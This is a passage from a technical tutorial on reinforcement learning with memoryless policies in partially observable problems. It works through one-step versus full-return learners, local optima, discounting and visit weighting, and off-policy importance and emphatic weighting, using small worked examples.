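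The left path gives a reward of 0 on entering B, then 1, then −1, for a total of 0. The right path gives a reward of 0 on entering C, then −1, then 3, for a total of 2. The stored values are averages of full returns. To choose at A, the learner looks one step ahead and compares the stored values of B and C.

If the learner always goes right, it learns a value of 3 from E and 2 from C. Because B shares E's value, left seems worth 3 and right only 2, so the learner switches to left. If it always goes left, it learns 0 from B and −1 from D. Because C shares D's value, right seems worth −1, and the learner stays on the left. With any mixture of the two, left seems better by 1. Under a deterministic policy, the values are correct for every state the learner visits, but its choice also depends on the value it assigns to a state it doesn't visit.

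Other arrangements of the rewards, with the same totals, make the learner alternate endlessly or create two stable policies. In the second case, a learner that starts by going right at most a quarter of the time gets stuck going left.

These failures are consistent with the policy improvement theorem. As in the corridor problem of Eberhard and colleagues, they come from looking ahead with stored state values. A learner that stored full-return action values at A would get 0 for left and 2 for right, because A corresponds to only one state. Young and Sutton note that Monte Carlo policy gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly from full returns, avoid these problems because they follow an unbiased estimate of the slope of the true return. These methods can be slow and noisy, which is one reason to use stored values.

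Changing the policy gradually doesn't help if the values rank the wrong actions highest. Young and Sutton ran Q-learning and two actor-critic learners, which keep a gradually changing policy alongside a table of state values. One of the two trained its values on full returns and the other on one-step backups, but both chose actions by looking one step ahead. In 30 runs each, all three learners consistently ended at the worst policy. Q-learning at first moved toward the better policy, then moved away from it as its values became more accurate.

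A neural network can produce the same effect even when states aren't explicitly merged. Young and Sutton gave each state its own range of a single input number, ordered so that a network with two hidden units couldn't fit all the values separately. On the worst-case problem, this network usually ended at the worse policy, but in seven of 30 runs the two actions had similar values and the policy kept switching between them. A network with four hidden units learned the better policy, though very slowly.

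If the policy varies continuously with the table entries, there must be a table where both stop changing. Young and Sutton point out that this removes the forced alternation but doesn't make the resulting policy good. The driver's one-step tie at p = 1/3 is a mild example.

### Local optima

The driver's true return has a single peak, so a learner that takes small steps based on full returns always reaches it. With more than one observation, the true return may have several peaks. In a small example from Pendrith and McGarity, the learner sees observation A and then observation B, and chooses action 0 or 1 at each. The reward comes after the choice at B and depends on both actions, but at B the learner doesn't remember its action at A.

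| Action at A | Action at B | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

The best policy is to take action 1 both times. But a learner that takes action 0 both times earns 1. Changing only its choice at A lowers this to 0, and changing only its choice at B lowers it to −2, so neither change looks better under accurate values. Pendrith and McGarity compare the table to a game in which each observation is a separate player. Both "always 0" and "always 1" are Nash equilibria, because no player can do better by changing only its own action. In an MDP, every such equilibrium is an optimal policy.

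Random policies don't remove the trap. If the learner takes action 1 with probability u at A and v at B, its true return is

J = 1 − u − 3v + 5uv

Each observation comes up exactly once per episode, so the differences between full-return entries are the slopes, 5v − 1 at A and 5u − 3 at B. If the learner moves u and v by small steps in proportion to these slopes, the outcome depends on which side of the line u + v = 0.8 it starts on. From u = v = 1/2 it reaches the best policy, and from u = v = 0.3 it ends up always taking action 0.

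Jaakkola and colleagues describe any policy at which no entry is above average as a local maximum, but one such policy on that line is a saddle point. At u = 0.6 and v = 0.2, both slopes are zero and the return is 0.4, yet raising u and v together increases the return, as does lowering them together. The algorithm would stop there if it had exact values. In practice this matters little, since noise in the estimates would push the learner off.

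### Is the best policy at least stable?

A learner that can get stuck may still be useful if it stays at the best policy once it gets there. Pendrith and McGarity call a policy a learning equilibrium if it doesn't change when the learner replaces every entry with the value that its method would estimate under that policy. They prove that the best memoryless policies are learning equilibria for first-visit Monte Carlo estimation with undiscounted returns. (They also show that discounting breaks the result.)

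The proof compares two policies that differ only at one observation, x. A change at x doesn't affect the first-visit weights or the probability Pₓ of reaching x at all. Only the return from the first visit onward can differ:

J(π′) − J(π) = Pₓ [V′(x) − V(x)]

Here V(x) and V′(x) are the first-visit values of x under the old and new policies. Any change of action at x that raises the first-visit value also raises the true return, so no such change exists if the old policy already has the highest possible true return.

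One-step methods have no such guarantee, and the same four-policy table is a counterexample. Both actions at A lead to B without reward, so a one-step learner gives both the stored value of B. Pendrith and McGarity argue that a learner with equal values for the two actions will choose each action at A about equally often. At B, action 0 then averages (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 and action 1 averages (−2 + 2)/2 = 0, so the learner abandons action 1 there. It ends up fluctuating between policies with returns of 1 and 0, even if it started with the best policy.

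The argument depends on how the learner breaks ties. A learner that kept its current action in a tie would stay at the best policy. But a small change to the rewards removes the tie. If action 0 at A gives an extra immediate reward of 0.1, its one-step entry is always 0.1 higher than action 1's. The learner takes action 0 at A, learns that action 0 is better at B as well, and earns 1.1, while the best policy still earns 2.

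Targets that blend one-step backups with full returns can fail too. In Pendrith and McGarity's example, each episode starts at A or B with equal probability. From B the learner always goes to C, while at A it can go to C or stop for an immediate reward. The reward at C is 1 if the learner came from A and 0 if it came from B, so going to C from A is worth 1. The stored value of C, V, is below 1/2 because the learner sometimes stops at A and so reaches C more often from B. With γ = 1 and trace parameter λ, the entry for going from A to C is λ + (1 − λ)V, which is less than (1 + λ)/2 for every λ below 1. The learner therefore wrongly prefers to stop when the stopping reward is between (1 + λ)/2 and 1, although the possible loss shrinks as λ approaches 1.

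### When an observation comes up twice

The stability theorem has a gap that affects the driver but not these examples. In its proof, V′(x) is the value of using the new action at every visit to x. Pendrith and McGarity define the table entry as the value of taking the action at the first visit and following the old policy afterwards. The two values are the same if x can come up only once per episode, but they may differ otherwise.

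Suppose exiting at s1 pays 2, with the other payoffs unchanged. Always exiting then earns 2 and always continuing earns 1, so always exiting is the best deterministic memoryless policy. Under that policy, the entry for EXIT is 2, but the entry for CONTINUE is 4, because a driver who deviates once at s1 goes on to exit at s2. A greedy learner would therefore switch to always continuing, and its return would fall from 2 to 1.

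The original payoffs cause a similar problem for random policies. The driver's first-visit entries are 0 for EXIT and 4 − 3p for CONTINUE, so CONTINUE looks better even at p = 2/3, which maximizes the return. A driver who adjusts p in small steps toward the action with the higher entry therefore keeps raising p until it reaches 1, and earns 1 per trip instead of 4/3.

For policies that differ slightly, counting every visit, as the policy improvement theorem does, solves the problem and makes the two entries equal at p = 2/3. For larger changes, *Action Value Based Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (Perkins, 2001) solves it by defining an action's value as the return that follows if the learner takes that action at every visit to the observation.

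### Tests on problems with known answers

Jaakkola and colleagues published their algorithm without experiments. Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, tested a modified version on four problems. Their learner updates its policy at every step instead of waiting for accurate values, and it gives old returns less and less weight because they came from older policies. It changes each action's probability in proportion to how far the action's entry is above or below the unweighted average of the entries at that observation. Every action keeps a probability of at least 0.02, so exploration never stops.

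The simplest problem has two hidden states, and Singh and colleagues used it to show the value of randomizing. The learner started by choosing one action 90% of the time and moved toward choosing each action with equal probability, which is the best memoryless policy.

The second problem is a version of rock-paper-scissors with five options, against an opponent that tracks how often the learner has made each choice and exploits any imbalance. The best strategy is to play two of the options a third of the time each and the other three a ninth of the time each. After 50,000 steps, all five learned probabilities were within 0.01 of these values.

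In the other two problems, the learner beat the best deterministic memoryless policy. One is an 11-cell grid world where the learner senses only whether there are walls to its left and right and whether it has reached one of the two final cells. The learner earned a reward of 0.047 per step, compared with 0.024 for the best deterministic memoryless policy. A method with memory had earned 0.12, so most of the achievable reward still required memory.

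In the last problem, the learner assigns three types of jobs to three servers, each of which is fastest at one type. It sees the type of the waiting job but not how busy the servers are. Sending every job to its fastest server successfully places 87% of jobs, and the learned policy placed 95%. Half of all jobs are of the first type, so their fastest server fills up. The learner sent about a quarter of these jobs to the server that specializes in the rarest type, a split that a deterministic memoryless policy can't make.

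Williams and Singh report single runs, which they say are typical of the repeated runs they checked. They also used constant step sizes, for which the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence. The experiments show that full returns and small steps work on small problems, but they don't include a one-step learner for comparison and give little evidence of how often learning would stop at a local optimum.

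In *Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs based on Action Values and Stochastic Optimization*, Perkins (2002) looked at local optima in a version of the same grid world that was small enough to evaluate all 256 deterministic memoryless policies. Of these, 118 never reach either final cell and lose 4 per episode in step penalties. Seventeen of the 118 are traps, in the sense that changing the action at any one observation produces another policy that never reaches a final cell. Apart from this plateau, the only local optimum is the best policy, with a return of about 0.30. A policy that gives every action some probability eventually reaches a final cell, so the learner of Williams and Singh couldn't get stuck on the plateau in quite the same way.

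*Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) found much worse results for one-step learners. The study trained policies in the form of decision trees, which people can read as a series of yes-or-no questions ending in an action. At the start of each decision, the learner's position could be anywhere. The learner can ask a question such as "is the horizontal coordinate at most 1?", which narrows the range of possible positions, or it can move, which resets the range. A deterministic policy that depends only on the current range is a decision tree, so learning such a tree is the same problem as finding a deterministic memoryless policy, with the range as the observation and the true position as the hidden state.

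Kohler and colleagues tested six algorithms on a grid of four cells, with one goal cell, where they could work out the best tree. Each question earned a small reward, ζ, which sets how much the learner gains from asking compared with moving. For every ζ between 0 and 1, the best tree asks one question, then goes right from the left column and down from the right column. They ran each algorithm 100 times at each of 100 values of ζ, and none found the best tree reliably. The most common result was a tree that asks no questions and always makes the same move. At ζ = 0.5, Q-learning produced such a tree in nearly all of its 100 runs.

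In a wider search over settings at ζ = 0.5, Q-learning found the best tree 3% of the time. When the learner could also see the true position, it found an optimal policy 50% of the time. The 50% includes runs at many poor settings, so comparing the two rates is more informative than either rate.

Kohler and colleagues attribute the failure to partial observability in general, but the one-step backup probably explains much of it. Every move resets the observation to "anywhere", so a one-step target adds the same stored value whichever cell the learner reaches. The reward for acting in the goal cell doesn't depend on the direction of the move either. With a fixed memoryless behavior policy, all four directions should therefore end up with equal learned values at each observation, like the two actions at A in the four-policy table, so those values would not favor moving toward the goal.

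Another of their results fits this explanation. Variants of Q-learning and Sarsa that use the true position in their targets during training, but not afterwards, found the best tree more often. The targets in these variants do depend on which cell the move led to.

The study also included a policy gradient learner, which was no more reliable at finding the best tree. This is weak evidence against using full returns, because such a learner looks for the best random policy, and for some values of ζ a random policy beats every tree. Kohler and colleagues made the learned policy deterministic before scoring it, so a learner could succeed in increasing the true return and still count as a failure.

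The same algorithms consistently found the best tree in a classification task in which the learner asks about a data point and then labels it. After each label, the next point is equally likely to be any of the four in the data set, whatever the learner did before. The learner's policy therefore has no effect on which hidden states lie behind an observation. Kohler and colleagues show that the problem is equivalent to an ordinary MDP.

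## How discounting changes the weights and the objective

The policy improvement theorem covers episodes with γ = 1 and average reward in endless tasks, but most learners set γ below 1, which makes the right objective less obvious. It could be the discounted return from the start, J_γ, or, for endless tasks, the average reward per step, g. A learner with a table of discounted values may maximize neither.

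In a fully observed MDP, one policy gives every state its highest possible discounted value, so the weighting of states matters less. Singh and colleagues show that such a policy may not exist when observations hide states. In one of their examples, the learner has a single choice, and whatever raises the value of one observation lowers the value of another. Comparing policies therefore requires deciding how much each observation counts. Weighting observations by the probability of starting in them gives J_γ, which Singh and colleagues reject for endless tasks because it gives too much weight to the start. They also consider weighting observations by how often the policy visits them, and find that this makes the discount factor irrelevant.

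### The discount factor cancels

Let d(s) and d(x) be the long-run fractions of time that the policy spends in hidden state s and at observation x. Let V_γ(s) be the expected discounted return from s, and V_γ(x) its average over the hidden states behind x, using the occupancy weights. Then

Σₓ d(x) V_γ(x) = g/(1 − γ)

To prove this, call the left side L. The product d(x) w(s | x), summed over x, is d(s), so L = Σₛ d(s) V_γ(s). Under the policy, each state value satisfies

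V_γ(s) = R(s) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s) V_γ(s′)

We average both sides with the weights d(s). The rewards average to g. The long-run frequencies stay the same from one step to the next, so Σₛ d(s) P(s′ | s) = d(s′), and the last term becomes γL. Hence L = g + γL, which gives L = g/(1 − γ).

If someone starts watching at a random moment in a long run, the expected reward is g at every step from then on, so the expected discounted return is g(1 + γ + γ² + …) = g/(1 − γ). The identity also holds for one-step values, because the averaged MDP has the same observation frequencies and the same average reward.

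Suppose again that the driver starts a new trip at s1 as soon as the last one ends. At p = 2/3 and γ = 1/2, the discounted values are 1 at s1 and 2.5 at s2. Their average, with weights of 3/5 and 2/5, is 1.6. A trip earns 4/3 and takes 5/3 steps on average, so g is 0.8, and g/(1 − γ) is also 1.6.

So the policy with the highest average of discounted values is the same for every γ, even γ = 0. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) concludes that under this objective γ is a setting of the algorithm rather than part of the goal.

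### The learner's policy still depends on γ

A learner that discounts does not always maximize average reward. Naik and colleagues give the example of choosing between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 five steps later. If both routes take equally long to return to the choice, the second earns twice as much reward per step. But a greedy learner chooses the first whenever γ⁵ is below 1/2, or γ is below about 0.87.

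The learner compares actions using the values of its current policy, and ignores how a new policy would redistribute its time. Baxter and Bartlett (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent*, a paper that dates from 2000, isolate what this leaves out. Write ∂ for the slope with respect to some parameter of the policy. Differentiating the identity gives

∂g = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∂π(a | x) Q_γ(s, a) + (1 − γ) Σₛ ∂d(s) V_γ(s)

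A learner that takes small steps on full discounted returns, with equal weight on every visit, follows the first sum. The second sum contains the change in the visit frequencies. Baxter and Bartlett prove that this sum is at most a constant times (1 − γ) times the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before the starting state has little effect on where the process is.

On the endless road, the value of s2 exceeds that of s1 by (4 − 3p)/(1 + γp). Continuing at s1 gains γ times this difference, while continuing at s2 loses 3. The driver visits s2 p times as often as s1, so the gain and loss balance, and the driver stops adjusting p, when γ(4 − 3p)/(1 + γp) = 3p.

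| γ | p where the driver settles | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.39 | 0.796 |
| 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.834 |
| near 1 | 0.53 | 0.835 |

The identity holds in every row, but the best policies differ. The best p for average reward is about 0.53, below the 2/3 that maximizes the return per trip, because longer trips now delay the next one.

One-step backups do worse here. Every move on the endless road leads to X, so both actions' targets include the same stored value. Only the immediate rewards differ, and those favor EXIT at every p above 0. The driver ends up always exiting and earns nothing, whatever γ is.

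### Values measured against the average

The algorithm of Jaakkola and colleagues avoids this dependence on γ by measuring rewards relative to their long-run average, g. A state's value is then the expected sum of R − g from that state onward. At p = 2/3, g is 0.8 per step on the endless road, and the values are −0.48 for s1 and 0.72 for s2. Continuing gains 1.2 at s1 and loses 3 at s2, for a weighted total of 3/5 × 1.2 − 2/5 × 3 = −0.48. The driver therefore exits more often, which moves p toward the optimum of 0.53.

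These values are harder to estimate because the learner must also estimate g and can raise γ toward 1 only gradually. One schedule that works sets γ to 1 − K^(−1/4) after K visits to an observation, so γ is only 0.9 after 10,000 visits. Jaakkola and colleagues note that much faster schedules are possible.

One alternative is to choose a γ close to 1. In a fully observed MDP, any γ above some critical level leads to a policy that also maximizes average reward, but Naik and colleagues point out that this level depends on the task's unknown dynamics. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) adds that a γ near 1 makes discounted algorithms converge slowly and can make them unstable.

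### Discounted visit counts

The discounted return from the start is still a sensible goal if 1 − γ really is the chance that the interaction ends after each step. This reading also gives a quick way to find the slope of J_γ. If episodes can end at random in this way, J_γ is an ordinary undiscounted return, so the undiscounted improvement theorem applies. The expected number of visits to s before the random end is

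m_γ(s) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

These are the discounted visit counts. Todorov (2025), in *Equivalence of stochastic and deterministic policy gradients*, describes them in the same way. The slope is

∂J_γ = Σₛ m_γ(s) Σₐ ∂π(a | x) Q_γ(s, a)

Discounting thus applies twice. Q_γ discounts the rewards that follow a visit, and m_γ discounts the visit itself according to how late in the episode it happens. A learner that updates equally at every visit applies only the first discount.

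If each state has its own action probabilities, this omission doesn't affect where learning ends up, because the best action in a state doesn't depend on how heavily the learner weights that state. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* that plain counts still lead to the best discounted return in this case. When two hidden states share an observation, their weights determine the compromise between them, so a learner with the wrong weights settles on the wrong compromise.

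### The driver with a discount factor of 1/2

Go back to separate trips, with γ = 1/2. Exiting at s1 pays nothing, and every other payoff comes one step after the start, so the discounted return is half the usual curve:

J_γ(p) = ½(4p − 3p²) = 2p − 1.5p²

Halving a curve doesn't move its peak. The best policy is still p = 2/3, now worth 4/3 − 2/3 = 2/3.

The state-level values are unchanged except for CONTINUE at s1, which is now worth ½(4 − 3p) = 2 − 1.5p. Raising p therefore gains 2 − 1.5p per visit to s1 and loses 3 per visit to s2.

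With plain counts, there is one visit to s1 per trip and p visits to s2. The update is

(2 − 1.5p) − 3p = 2 − 4.5p

and is zero at p = 4/9. The discounted return there is 2 × 4/9 − 1.5 × 16/81 = 8/9 − 8/27 = 16/27, or about 0.59, which is one ninth less than 2/3.

With discounted counts, visits to s2 count for p/2. The update is

(2 − 1.5p) − 1.5p = 2 − 3p

which is the slope of J_γ, and the driver settles at 2/3. The plain-count driver exits too often because a payoff at s2 counts in full when the driver chooses there, but for only half when the driver chooses at s1.

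For other discount factors, plain counts lead to p = 4γ/(3 + 3γ), and the driver loses a fraction ((1 − γ)/(1 + γ))² of the best discounted return. At γ = 0.9, the loss is only 0.3%.

Thomas (2014), in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, gives two ways to get the discounted counts. The learner can cut each episode short at random, with probability 1 − γ after every step, and then learn without discounting. Or it can keep the whole episode and multiply each update by γᵗ, which wastes less data. (Perkins, too, discounts from the start of the episode when defining action values.)

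### An update that may have no objective

Updates that combine plain counts with discounted values don't follow the slope of J_γ. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, prove that for episodic tasks they need not follow the slope of any function.

They first rewrite the update as a weighted sum of the slopes of the state values V_γ(s). Each state's weight is its starting probability plus 1 − γ times the expected number of later visits. For the driver at γ = 1/2, the weights are 1 and p/2, and the slopes of the two state values are 2 − 3p and −3. The first term of the sum, 2 − 3p, is the true slope of J_γ. The second, −1.5p, adds a push toward exiting, as if some trips began at s2.

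In the counterexample, a learner continues from a first state to a second with probability u, and otherwise stops with no reward. In the second state, it collects a reward of 1 with probability v. With plain counts, the update is γv for u and u for v. If these updates were the slopes of a smooth function, the slope in u would change with v at the same rate as the slope in v changes with u. The rates are γ and 1, so no such function exists when γ is below 1. With discounted counts, both rates are γ, and the updates are the slopes of J_γ = γuv.

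This learner still reaches the best policy, because both updates are always positive. The more worrying example in Nota and Thomas has one parameter, the probability p of taking action 1 in every state, and sets γ to 0. In the first state, action 1 earns 1 and action 2 loses 1. In the second, action 1 loses 2 but leads to a reward of 100, while action 2 earns 2 but leads to a loss of 100. Action 1 is better with or without discounting. But the learner ignores everything beyond the immediate reward and counts both states equally, so raising p seems to gain 2 in the first state and lose 4 in the second. The learner therefore ends up always taking action 2, which gives the lowest possible return in both cases.

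This failure occurs even though the update has an objective. With one parameter, any continuous update is the slope of some function, and the driver's update, 2 − 4.5p, is the slope of 2p − 2.25p². The update fails because that function has little to do with what anyone wants. A discount factor of 0 is extreme, but Nota and Thomas say that long episodes allow similar examples at 0.99 or higher. They also point out that partial observability reliably forces states to share a policy, so the setup isn't contrived.

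They then reviewed the eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library. All eight leave out the factor γᵗ, and only one of the accompanying papers acknowledges the omission. Two of the papers make false claims about which gradient their algorithms follow. The current version of the study, revised in October 2026, limits the theorem to the plain episodic update. Several of the eight algorithms also reuse old data, add entropy terms or rescale the update, and the theorem doesn't establish what those algorithms do.

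### Why leaving out the factor often works

Part of the answer is that few people want to maximize J_γ. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, note that practitioners usually judge policies by undiscounted return. By that standard, the plain counts are correct and the discounted values are the approximation. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) sets up the problem the same way.

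In an example from Thomas, a position moves from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 whatever the learner does, and the learner loses the squared distance between its action and the position. It must use the same average action throughout. At γ = 1/2, an average action of about 0.01 gives the best discounted return, because the first few steps carry nearly all the weight. Weighting all steps equally gives an average action of about 0.5, which most users would prefer.

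Thomas argues that such learners also act more like maximizers of average reward in endless tasks. The proof is for a rescaled update called the natural gradient, and it works only if Σₛ ∂d(s) V_γ(s), the sum in Baxter and Bartlett's split, is zero. The sum is zero if the policy does not affect how often each state occurs, which is not true for the driver.

Zhang and colleagues ran PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, on simulated robots. Even when the goal was undiscounted return, the best discount factor for the learned values was always below 1. This was partly because discounting reduces noise, but they also found evidence that neural networks can represent values with a shorter horizon more easily. Including γᵗ in the policy update makes the network learn almost nothing from late data, because at γ = 0.99 the 500th step of an episode counts for less than 1% as much as the first.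 But the version with γᵗ did better on tasks they built in which the reward changes sign partway through, so that late steps mislead a learner with a discounted goal.

The choice between discounted and plain counts matters little when γ is near 1. Wang and colleagues prove that, after rescaling, the two update directions differ by at most a constant times 1 − γ, even when states share parameters. In their experiments with neural networks, the two versions generally became more alike as γ rose. At lower discount factors, the version using plain counts often learned faster, though not always.

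*Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods* (2023) describes a method meant to get the right weights without discarding late data. The method keeps the plain sampling and multiplies each update by a learned correction, which depends on the state and varies less than γᵗ does. But if the correction depends only on the observation, which is the same at both junctions, it scales the driver's updates at both by the same factor, and p still settles at 4/9. The factor γᵗ differs between the two visits because the training program can record the step number, even though the driver's policy can't use it.

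## Learning from data that another policy gathered

A training program's records can also help when the data come from a different policy. Suppose the driver has a log of trips made at b = 1/2 and wants to use it to find a better policy without driving again. Q-learning on this log produces a policy that always exits, which earns 0. The log contains enough information to find the best memoryless policy if the learner weights the data correctly, even though Singh and colleagues ruled out separating exploration from control in POMDPs.

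### Importance weighting

Importance weighting estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another by multiplying each sample by the ratio of its two probabilities. Here the samples are trips, and the ratio is the trip's probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the behavior policy.

The probability of a trip is a product of factors from the road and factors from the driver. The road's factors are the same under both policies and cancel, which leaves one ratio per step:

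ρ = π(a | x) / b(a | x)

The learner can compute this without knowing the hidden state. It needs only the two action probabilities at X, and the behavior policy must sometimes take every action that the target policy takes. For a target policy with p = 2/3, the log gives:

| Trip | Share of the log | Product of ratios | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXIT at s1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| CONTINUE, then EXIT | 1/4 | 4/3 × 2/3 = 8/9 | 4 |
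| CONTINUE twice | 1/4 | 4/3 × 4/3 = 16/9 | 1 |

The weighted average payoff is 8/9 + 4/9 = 4/3, the true return of the target policy, although nobody has driven with it.

### Ratios after the visit and ratios before it

A learner that improves its policy in small steps needs the values of both actions at each visit to X. For any visit, the product of ratios splits into those for actions taken earlier in the trip and those for actions taken later. The later ratios correct the return. Of the logged drivers who continue at s1, half then exit for 4 and half continue again for 1. Weighted by their later ratios, 2/3 and 4/3, these payoffs average 2, which is the correct value of 4 − 3p at p = 2/3.

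If the learner uses only the later ratios, it has the right state-level action values for the target policy, but it still averages them with the behavior policy's occupancy weights. In this log, two thirds of the visits are to s1 and one third are to s2. The entry for CONTINUE exceeds the entry for EXIT by

2/3 × (4 − 3p) − 1/3 × 3 = 5/3 − 2p

The driver therefore settles at p = 5/6, with a true return of 1.25, exactly what the behavior policy earned. A driver with p = 5/6 would reach s2 on five trips out of six, but only half of the logged trips reach it, so the log gives too little weight to the junction where exiting is right.

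The same calculation gives p = 4/3 − b for any b of at least 1/3. If the driver collects new data at 5/6 and repeats the process, it returns to 1/2, and the two policies alternate forever. If the driver instead replaced the log after every small step, it would avoid this cycle, in line with the policy improvement theorem, and reach 2/3.

Including the earlier ratios corrects the weights without new data. A visit to s2 always follows a CONTINUE at s1, so its weight gains an extra factor of p/b. The log averages b such visits per trip, and b × p/b = p, which is how often the target policy would reach s2. The difference between the two actions is now proportional to 4 − 6p, so the driver settles at p = 2/3 for any b strictly between 0 and 1. The behavior policy again affects only how precise the estimates are.

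*Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings* (Graves, Imani and colleagues, 2021) credits this reweighting of whole trajectories to work from 2000. Its weakness is that variance can grow quickly over a long series of choices, because the ratios multiply. On the driver's short road, the weighted payoffs have a variance of 2.17 per trip, slightly less than the 2.22 of unweighted payoffs collected at p = 2/3. But in a task with a long series of such choices and the same two policies, each choice multiplies the mean squared weight by 10/9. After 100 choices it is about 38,000, so a few episodes with large weights dominate the average and the learner needs far more data.

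### A ratio for each observation is not enough

A learner can avoid long products by replacing them with their average in each hidden state, which is the target policy's expected number of visits to that state divided by the behavior policy's. For the driver, this ratio is 1 at s1 and p/b at s2. It gives the same correction with less noise. Graves and colleagues describe several methods that estimate such ratios from data.

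But these methods need the state. A learner that sees only X can estimate just one ratio, (1 + p)/(1 + b), for all visits to X. Multiplying every update at X by the same number leaves visits to s1 twice as common as visits to s2, so the driver still settles at 5/6. A neural network of any size that computes the ratio from the observation has the same limitation.

The problem also affects evaluation. At p = 2/3 the driver makes 5/3 visits to X per trip, and the average reward per visit is 2/3 after correcting for the log's action frequencies. Their product gives an estimate of 10/9 per trip, while the true return is 4/3, even though the ratio for X was exactly right. *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) states that such estimators are biased when an observation replaces the state. It considers behavior policies that depend on the hidden state, but the driver's log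 leads to a biased estimate even with a behavior policy that depends only on X.

The product of ratios works because it depends on earlier actions, which carry information about the hidden state, so it can differ between visits with the same observation. The target policy remains memoryless because only the training program uses this information.

### Policies that take over partway through

Correcting the later actions but not the earlier ones might seem to answer a different question: how well would the target policy do if it took over from the behavior policy at a random moment? Graves and colleagues call this the excursions objective. It is the target policy's state values, averaged over the states that the behavior policy visits:

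J_exc(p) = Σₛ d_b(s) V_p(s)

This objective makes sense for a learner that learns many skills from one stream of experience and may start using any of them wherever it is. It makes less sense for a new policy that will run from the start of each episode, where Graves and colleagues recommend weighting by the starting states.

For the driver at b = 1/2, the objective is

2/3 × (4p − 3p²) + 1/3 × (4 − 3p)

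The objective's slope is 5/3 − 4p, so its maximum is at p = 5/12. The true return there is about 1.146, less than the behavior policy's 1.25. The driver exits too often because the objective treats a third of all trips as if they began at s2, where exiting is right.

So 5/6 doesn't maximize this objective either. Using the later ratios alone leaves out part of its slope: a change in p also changes how often the target policy moves from s1 to s2 after it takes over. Imani, Graves and White (2018), in *An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings*, prove that the full slope has the usual form if each state gets the weight

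m(s′) = d_b(s′) i(s′) + γ Σ m(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

where the sum runs over s and a. They call m(s) the emphatic weighting. The function i(s), called the interest, says how much the learner cares about starting the target policy in s. A state matters both because the policy may start there and because it may arrive from other states that matter.

With equal interest in both junctions, m(s1) is 2/3 and m(s2) is 1/3 + 2p/3. Raising p gains 4 − 3p at s1 and loses 3 at s2, and weighting these by m gives 5/3 − 4p, as it should. The learner can estimate the weighting as it goes through a trip by keeping a running number F, which starts at the first interest and then follows

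F ← i + γ ρ F

where ρ is the ratio for the action just taken. If the interest is 1 at the first step and 0 afterwards, and γ is 1, F is simply the product of the earlier ratios. The correction that led to p = 2/3 is therefore an emphatic weighting with interest only in the start of the trip. An interest that depends on the observation can't express this, since both junctions produce X, but a training program knows when each trip begins.

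| Weighting of visits, with b = 1/2 | Relative weight of s1 and s2 | Resting p | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior policy's visits | 1 to 1/2 | 5/6 | 1.25 |
| Emphatic, equal interest | 1 to 1/2 + p | 5/12 | 1.146 |
| Emphatic, interest at the start only | 1 to p | 2/3 | 1.333 |

OffPAC, an earlier off-policy actor-critic algorithm, uses the weighting in the first row. Imani and colleagues built a three-state problem in which this weighting works very badly. In the starting state, action A0 leads to S1 and A1 leads to S2. The actor, the part of the learner that chooses actions, can't distinguish S1 from S2. The correct action is A0 in S1 and A1 in S2, and the reward for the correct action is larger in S1. The behavior policy picks A1 three quarters of the time, so 12.5% of its visits are to S1 and 37.5% are to S2.

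Suppose A0 gives a reward of 2 in S1 and A1 gives a reward of 1 in S2, the upper limits in the paper's version with continuous actions. Under the behavior policy's weights, A0 is worth 0.125 × 2 = 0.25 and A1 is worth 0.375, so A1 appears better. But a target policy that picks A0 90% of the time mostly goes to S1. Without discounting, the emphatic weights are then 0.575 for S1 and 0.425 for S2, so A0 is worth 1.15 and A1 is worth 0.425.

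Imani and colleagues started both kinds of learner at this nearly optimal policy and gave them exact action values. The learner with OffPAC's weights moved away from the policy and came to prefer A1, while the learner with emphatic weights reached the optimum. Errors in the action values therefore can't explain OffPAC's failure.

They also tried blending the two weightings to reduce variance. An equal blend still found the optimum, and even a quarter of the emphatic weighting did much better than none. For the driver, a blend with a share λ of the emphatic weighting leads to p = (5/6)/(1 + λ). At λ = 1/4 this is 2/3, the best policy for the true return, but only because b was 1/2. Both weightings are wrong for a driver who starts at the beginning of the road.

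Estimating the weighting was harder on longer problems. In a version with 11 states, learners that used the running estimate did worse than a learner with the exact weights. Two sources of error are the variance of the products and the ratios in F that were computed from older versions of the target policy. With continuous actions, the exact weights helped, but the running estimate did no better than the earlier method.

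Graves and colleagues later trained a separate function to predict the emphatic weighting, and their method matched or outperformed OffPAC in all their tests. It probably wouldn't help a driver whose function takes only X as input, for the same reason that other ratios defined on observations don't. In the three-state problem only the actor has to treat S1 and S2 as the same.

OffPAC often works well anyway. As with the discounted counts, the weighting matters only when states share a policy. Graves and colleagues suggest that large neural networks may come close to treating every state separately, but a larger network doesn't help the driver, whose input is identical at both junctions.

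### Replay buffers

Many learners store their experience in a replay buffer and train repeatedly on samples from it. The buffer usually contains episodes from many versions of the policy. Even if each version depended only on the current observation, the mixture may behave like a policy that depends on the hidden state.

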